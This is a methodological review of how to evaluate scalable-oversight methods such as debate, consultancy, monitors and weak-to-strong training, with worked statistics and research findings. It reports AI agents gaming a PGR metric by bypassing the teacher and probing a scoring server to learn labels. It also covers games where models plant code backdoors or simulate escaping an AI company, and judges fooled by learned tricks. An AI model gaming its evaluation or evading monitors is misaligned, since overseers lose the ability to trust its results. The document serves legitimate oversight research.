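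Splitting results by the judge's starting opinion also helps. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, and asked all of them what they believed before the debate. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. Results for model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. When model judges with little diversity discussed a case as a panel, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, which the panel's overall accuracy would not have shown.

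Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues build the split between right and wrong answers into the measurement itself. They run each question twice, with the strong model (the agent) arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

where p_T is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The two come from separate runs and need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, so an agent that wants the judge's approval does somewhat better by telling the truth.

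Logarithms become infinite at a probability of zero, so the experiments use squared errors instead:

ASD = −[(p_T − 1)² + p_F²] + [p_T² + (p_F − 1)²] = 2(p_T − p_F)

The ASD ranges from −2 to 2. It is twice the difference a − b used earlier for assigned consultancy, calculated from the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero no matter how accurate the agent is.

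Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as agents. Some of the agents had a calculator.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was modest. In both conditions p_T and p_F add up to 1 or nearly 1, and the scores correspond to average probabilities on the true answer of about 85% for debate and 81% for the judge alone. Consultancy did far worse than ignoring the agent. The researchers suspect that the chance to ask questions made the judge easier to manipulate, although the consultants also had a different prompt from the debaters.

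The judge-alone score of 1.24 is an average, and it hides the questions on which the agent is rewarded for falsehood. When the judge ignores the agent, the agent gets the most reward by saying whatever the judge already believes, which is true on questions the judge gets right and false on the others. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also look at the worst scores, since a single rare failure could be catastrophic. The measure assumes that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like one that has chosen to deceive.

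ASD requires two runs per question. Like accuracy in assigned consultancy, ASD is a better guide to a protocol's value for training than to its accuracy in everyday use.

### An evaluator independent of the auxiliary

The final score should come from an answer key, people, or a model unrelated to the auxiliary. Otherwise a method can appear to work because it taught the target model to score well with a judge that shares the auxiliary's preferences or blind spots.

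*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how much this can matter by training a model on rewards from a rubric, then scoring its answers for coverage and against criteria written by physicians.

| Evaluator | Change in coverage | Change on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training reward | +17.7 points | −8.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from outside it | +5.5 points | −28.1 points |

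Both evaluators detected the trade-off, but it looked far more favourable in the related one's scores. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a way to measure such bias directly. Their main panel of judges included no model from the same generation as any debater. They deliberately added one judge from the same vendor as two of the debaters and reported its scores separately.

An evaluator from a different vendor isn't necessarily independent. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was fooled by tricks a model had learned against another judge. Rankings may carry over between independent evaluators even when absolute scores don't. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but gave the untrained model 33.7, where DeepSeek gave it 54.1. A second LLM evaluator is cheap, while human labels can be the most expensive part of a study.

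### Controls for each role

| Role of the auxiliary | Most informative controls | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Simplest use; no stronger than the target | Whether plain imitation works as well, and whether any gain remains without better answers to copy |
| Critic that labels training data | Simplest use; no stronger than the target; independent evaluator | Whether the labels add anything to the critic's own answers, beyond teaching its preferences |
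| Critic that advises a judge | Auxiliary alone; results split by whether it was right | Whether the judge improves on the critic's label or only copies it |
| Debater or consultant | Results split by whether it was right, for example with ASD; active part removed; matched compute | Whether the exchange favours true answers, and whether the arguments matter |
| Judge that supplies rewards | Same auxiliary in every condition; active part removed; independent evaluator | Whether the procedure, the judge model or a shared blind spot produced the gain |
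| Monitor | Same auxiliary in every condition; simplest use; active part removed | Whether the monitoring procedure improves on a plain prompt to the same model |
| Evaluator | Same auxiliary in every condition; independent evaluator | Whether the result survives a change of scorer |

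## Designing and analysing a controlled comparison

To separate a method's effect from that of its auxiliary model, researchers can use a factorial design, testing a weak and a strong auxiliary both with and without the method. Suppose a small model judges whether answers are correct. Without the method, the judge receives only a critic's label. The method adds the critic's argument and a reply from the model that wrote the answer. The weak critic is a copy of the judge, and the strong critic is a much larger model. The accuracies below are invented.

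| | Weak critic | Strong critic | Effect of the stronger critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method off | 60% | 76% | +16 |
| Method on | 64% | 82% | +18 |
| Effect of the method | +4 | +6 | Interaction: +2 |

Comparing only the weak critic without the method (60%) and the strong critic with it (82%) would show a gain of 22 points. The method adds 4 of those points when measured with the weak critic, leaving 18 for the stronger critic, or 6 when measured with the strong critic, leaving 16. The interaction is the difference between the method's two gains, 6 − 4 = 2 points.

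The 22 points therefore split into either 16 for the critic and 6 for the method, or 18 and 4, depending on which change comes first. Averaging the two orders credits 17 points to the critic and 5 to the method. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and it splits the interaction equally between the two changes. The method's actual effect is 4 points with one critic and 6 with the other, so papers should report both figures alongside the average.

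Researchers who can run only one extra condition should usually choose the strong critic with the method off, because that shows whether the method adds anything to the system they have built. The 4-point effect is more useful to developers of the most capable model, because their critic can't be stronger than the model it checks.

### How many items the comparison needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If each condition uses its own random sample of items, the number needed per condition is

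n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the effect and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the conditions compared, with p the accuracy in each. For the method's effect with the strong critic, V is 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.33 and δ is 0.06, so n is about 720.

| Effect to detect | Size | Items per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger critic, method off | 16 points | 130 |
| Method, averaged over both critics | 5 points | 630 |
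| Method, strong critic | 6 points | 720 |
| Method, weak critic | 4 points | 2,300 |
| Interaction | 2 points | 15,700 |

Estimating the interaction takes far more data than estimating anything else in the table. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction is the difference between two noisy differences, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, estimating it takes 4² = 16 times the sample. In the invented example, the interaction is two-fifths as large, so estimating it takes 25 times the sample.

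Large interactions take far fewer items to detect. Xu's rule for comparing transcripts added 24 points with two runs and nothing with one, and about 110 items per condition would be enough to detect an interaction of that size.

A study that is too small can also overestimate the size of an effect. With 720 items per condition, the interaction in the example has a standard error of 3.3 points, so only an estimate above 6.5 points or below −6.5 would be significant. A significant estimate would therefore be at least three times the size of the true effect, and could have the wrong sign.

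Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there isn't one. If the method's measured effect were zero with 720 items per condition, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −4 to +4 points. To claim that a method adds nothing, researchers should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, such as 2 points in either direction, and check that the whole interval falls inside that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference the procedure detects must be a false alarm.

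### Using the same items in every condition

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by giving every condition the same questions. Some questions are hard with or without the method, and comparing answers to the same question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences.

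In the example, the method might correct the judge's verdict on 10% of items and make it wrong on 4%, for a net gain of 6 points. The per-item difference is then +1 on 10% of items, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136, compared with 0.33 for independent samples, so the number of items needed falls from 720 to about 300.

How much pairing reduces the number of items needed depends on how often the two conditions disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p), about half the unpaired variance. By that rule, detecting the 6-point effect takes about 360 items. If pairing also halves the variance of the interaction, detecting the interaction still takes about 7,900. Wang studied tests scored for correct answers, so the rule may not hold for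 judges' verdicts or safety ratings.

Running each item several times reduces the noise further, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Miller's formula for the required number of questions separates the two sources of noise:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the difference between the two conditions' average scores. The σ² terms measure how much each condition's score varies across repeats of the same question, and K is the number of repeats. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More repeats can't reduce ω², so only adding questions can offset it.

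In Wang's example, two typical models tested on HumanEval's 164 coding problems must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to reach significance. A paired test needs a difference of about 8 points, or 2 to 4 points if researchers also average over repeated answers.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones. In debates about stories, for example, several questions may be about the same story, and a judge who misunderstands it may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

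### Noise from the choice of models

Adding items doesn't reduce uncertainty about which models to use. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%, although judges reacted somewhat differently to the wordings. In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

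A factorial experiment with one weak and one strong auxiliary has this problem too. The two models will differ in training data, style and leniency as well as strength, so even with thousands of items, researchers can't tell which of these caused the 16-point effect without testing more models. In Messing's safety test, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

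### A sweep over several auxiliaries

With four or more auxiliary models, researchers can plot the outcome against each auxiliary's score, once with the method off and once with it on. They should keep the target model, judge and items the same throughout. The score should measure how well the auxiliary performs its task in the method. A critic, for example, should be scored on how accurately it checks answers, not on how accurately it writes them.

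These invented results show three patterns the plot might reveal.

| Auxiliary's own score | Method off | Method on: vertical shift | Method on: steeper slope | Method on: no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 63 | 58 | 58 |
| 70 | 66 | 71 | 69 | 66 |
| 80 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 74 |
| 90 | 82 | 87 | 91 | 82 |

A vertical shift between the two lines means that the method adds the same amount whatever the auxiliary's strength. A steeper slope means that the method makes better use of strong auxiliaries, and here it adds nothing with the weakest one. If the lines coincide, the auxiliary's capability explains all the improvement across the table. If they converge, a method that helps today may stop helping as auxiliaries improve.

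The slopes can even have opposite signs. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

A regression can estimate the shift and the change of slope together:

y = a + b(x − t) + cM + dM(x − t)

M is 0 with the method off and 1 with it on, x is the auxiliary's score, and t is the target model's score on the same task. The coefficient d is how much the method changes the slope. Subtracting t from x makes c the method's effect when the auxiliary is as strong as the target, rather than when the auxiliary scores zero. If the target scores 70, c is 5 points in the vertical-shift column and 3 in the steeper-slope column.

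Each auxiliary gives only one point on the horizontal axis, however many items it handles. Four auxiliaries can show an obvious pattern, but they are too few to tell a straight line from a curve that levels off.

### Oversight curves measured in Elo

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed example of a capability sweep. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch or resist misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Engels, Baek and colleagues had up to 14 models play one another in both roles and used the win rates to give each model an Elo rating for each role. A Guard rated 400 points below a Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

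They then plotted these ratings against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which served as a measure of general ability. They expected a curve with three parts:

- Below some level of general ability g₁, the model can't play the game and its rating stays at a floor.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises in a straight line with slope α.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and further ability makes no difference.

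With α = 0.5, for example, a model that gains 100 points of general Elo gains 50 points in the game. Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and found all three parts of the curve. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data supported a floor or ceiling, or only a straight line.

| Game | What happened as models became stronger | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
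|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved and debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Both sides improved, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | Attackers improved much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | Monitors improved and the escaping AI stayed level | 9.4% |

The last column allows for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance of success have a 64% chance together. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

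Debate's 51.7% is far above the other games' results but barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 Elo points apart. All these models are now obsolete, and the debates used only 20 questions from each dataset.

The slopes, which show how success changes with model strength, are more informative than the success rates, but they don't always measure the ability they seem to. In the backdoor game, the slope was steep because stronger attackers were better at coding and so wrote more backdoors that worked. They were not better at hiding them, since reviewers found the working backdoors of stronger models no harder to spot.

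Engels and colleagues also did not include a condition without the method. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stronger judges won more debates, but they would probably have answered more of the questions correctly without any debate. Adding each judge's unaided accuracy to the plot would show whether debate improved accuracy or the results only reflected the judge's own ability.

### Gap recovered in weak-to-strong training

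Weak-to-strong training keeps the auxiliary model weak and varies the method. Burns and colleagues measure the result with performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the gap that the student closes between the weak teacher's score and a ceiling. The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

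When two training methods use the same teacher and student, neither a stronger teacher nor a stronger student can explain a difference in PGR. PGR is harder to compare across different teachers. Suppose the ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 75% with a 60% teacher has a PGR of 0.5, while one that reaches 84% with an 80% teacher has a PGR of only 0.4, despite being more accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models provided no meaningful insight and reported accuracy instead.

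PGR also doesn't show whether the teacher was needed. The student may already answer most questions correctly without it, or training on a small set of correct labels may improve the student more than training on the weak teacher's labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the available correct labels by the error of the student trained by the weak teacher. A value below 1 means training directly on the correct labels worked better.

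Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of Wen and colleagues' study, gives an example of PGR becoming a target. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for training methods that would raise it, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit. This search raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on chat preferences with the teacher and student fixed.

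Some of the agents' solutions bypassed the teacher. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it. On coding problems, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best, or changed one prediction at a time to learn the correct label from the change in PGR. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using such shortcuts, but a high PGR alone would not have revealed the shortcuts.

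Tests on new tasks are better evidence that the methods worked. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code, so part of its success came from the student's existing ability.

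The experiments included a baseline in which the student answered from a carefully tuned prompt, without any training. Another control would repeat each top method with the teacher's labels shuffled between examples. If the performance gap recovered (PGR) barely fell, the teacher had contributed little. The comparison should also control for computation, because one method with a PGR of 0.93 combined 16 separately trained models.

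Chen and colleagues' later study of automated researchers scored them on public safety benchmarks instead of PGR. This ties the result more directly to safety but requires other controls to rule out help from a stronger model.

### When a capability score is not enough

Two auxiliary models with the same score can contribute different things. In the tests of self-critique on small models, the Llama model with the lowest exam score was the best at revising harmful answers. General leaderboards are an especially rough guide, and Engels and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like to read. Using several model sizes from one family keeps more of the training constant, and repeating the sweep with a second family shows whether the pattern is specific to the first.

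Models can also share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more than unrelated models would.

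Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

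Similarity also mattered in training. Students gained less from weak teachers whose mistakes resembled their own, which suggests that some of the gain comes from knowledge the teacher has and the student lacks. In Goel and colleagues' averages, teachers scored 79.2%, the students they trained 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels 86.3%, giving a PGR of about 0.46. A student that combined everything it could learn from correct labels with all of its teacher's knowledge would have scored 89.2%, and using that score as the ceiling lowers PGR to 0.33.

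The same study compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Moving along the horizontal axis of a sweep may therefore change both the auxiliary's strength and how many errors it shares with the judge. The findings are correlational, and the researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable. However, an experiment can include auxiliaries with similar scores but different values of κ to help separate the effects of strength and shared errors.

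A ceiling on test scores can also make a method look less effective as the critic gets stronger. In the invented example, the method removes a tenth of the errors with the weak critic (from 40% to 36%) and a quarter with the strong one (from 24% to 18%). If a stronger critic had already brought accuracy to 96%, a method that removed half the remaining errors would add only 2 points. The lines on the plot would converge even though the method was removing a larger share of the errors. Using harder test items helps, as does reporting the share of errors removed alongside the change in points.

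For the most capable model, the strong-auxiliary column of the factorial table can't be filled, because no stronger model is available. Its developers can test auxiliaries up to the target's own level, but they have to extrapolate to judge how the method will work on the next model. They could check such extrapolations by fitting the curves to early generations of models and predicting the results for a later one. Burns and colleagues point out that today's models learned from text by people who could do the tasks, so a student's hidden knowledge may be easier to draw out now than it will be once students are more capable than any person. There may also be no correct labels then to train the ceiling model on, in which case researchers couldn't calculate PGR.

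### A reporting checklist

1. Name every model, with its version, settings and role, and state what each one could see.
2. Give the auxiliary's score on the task it performs, next to the scores of the target and the judge.
3. Report the outcome for all four combinations of method and auxiliary, or state which are missing.
4. Give the method's effect separately for each auxiliary, with a confidence interval from paired items, before giving any average.
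5. State the number of items, groups of related items, repeated runs and auxiliary models.
6. Give the smallest effect and the smallest interaction that the study could reliably detect.
7. Before claiming that a method adds nothing, set the largest difference that would count as negligible.
8. With PGR, give the three scores behind it and the student's score without the teacher.
9. Report how many methods, prompts and seeds were tried, and test the final choice on new data.
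10. Publish the results for each item, so that others can measure shared errors and recalculate the intervals.
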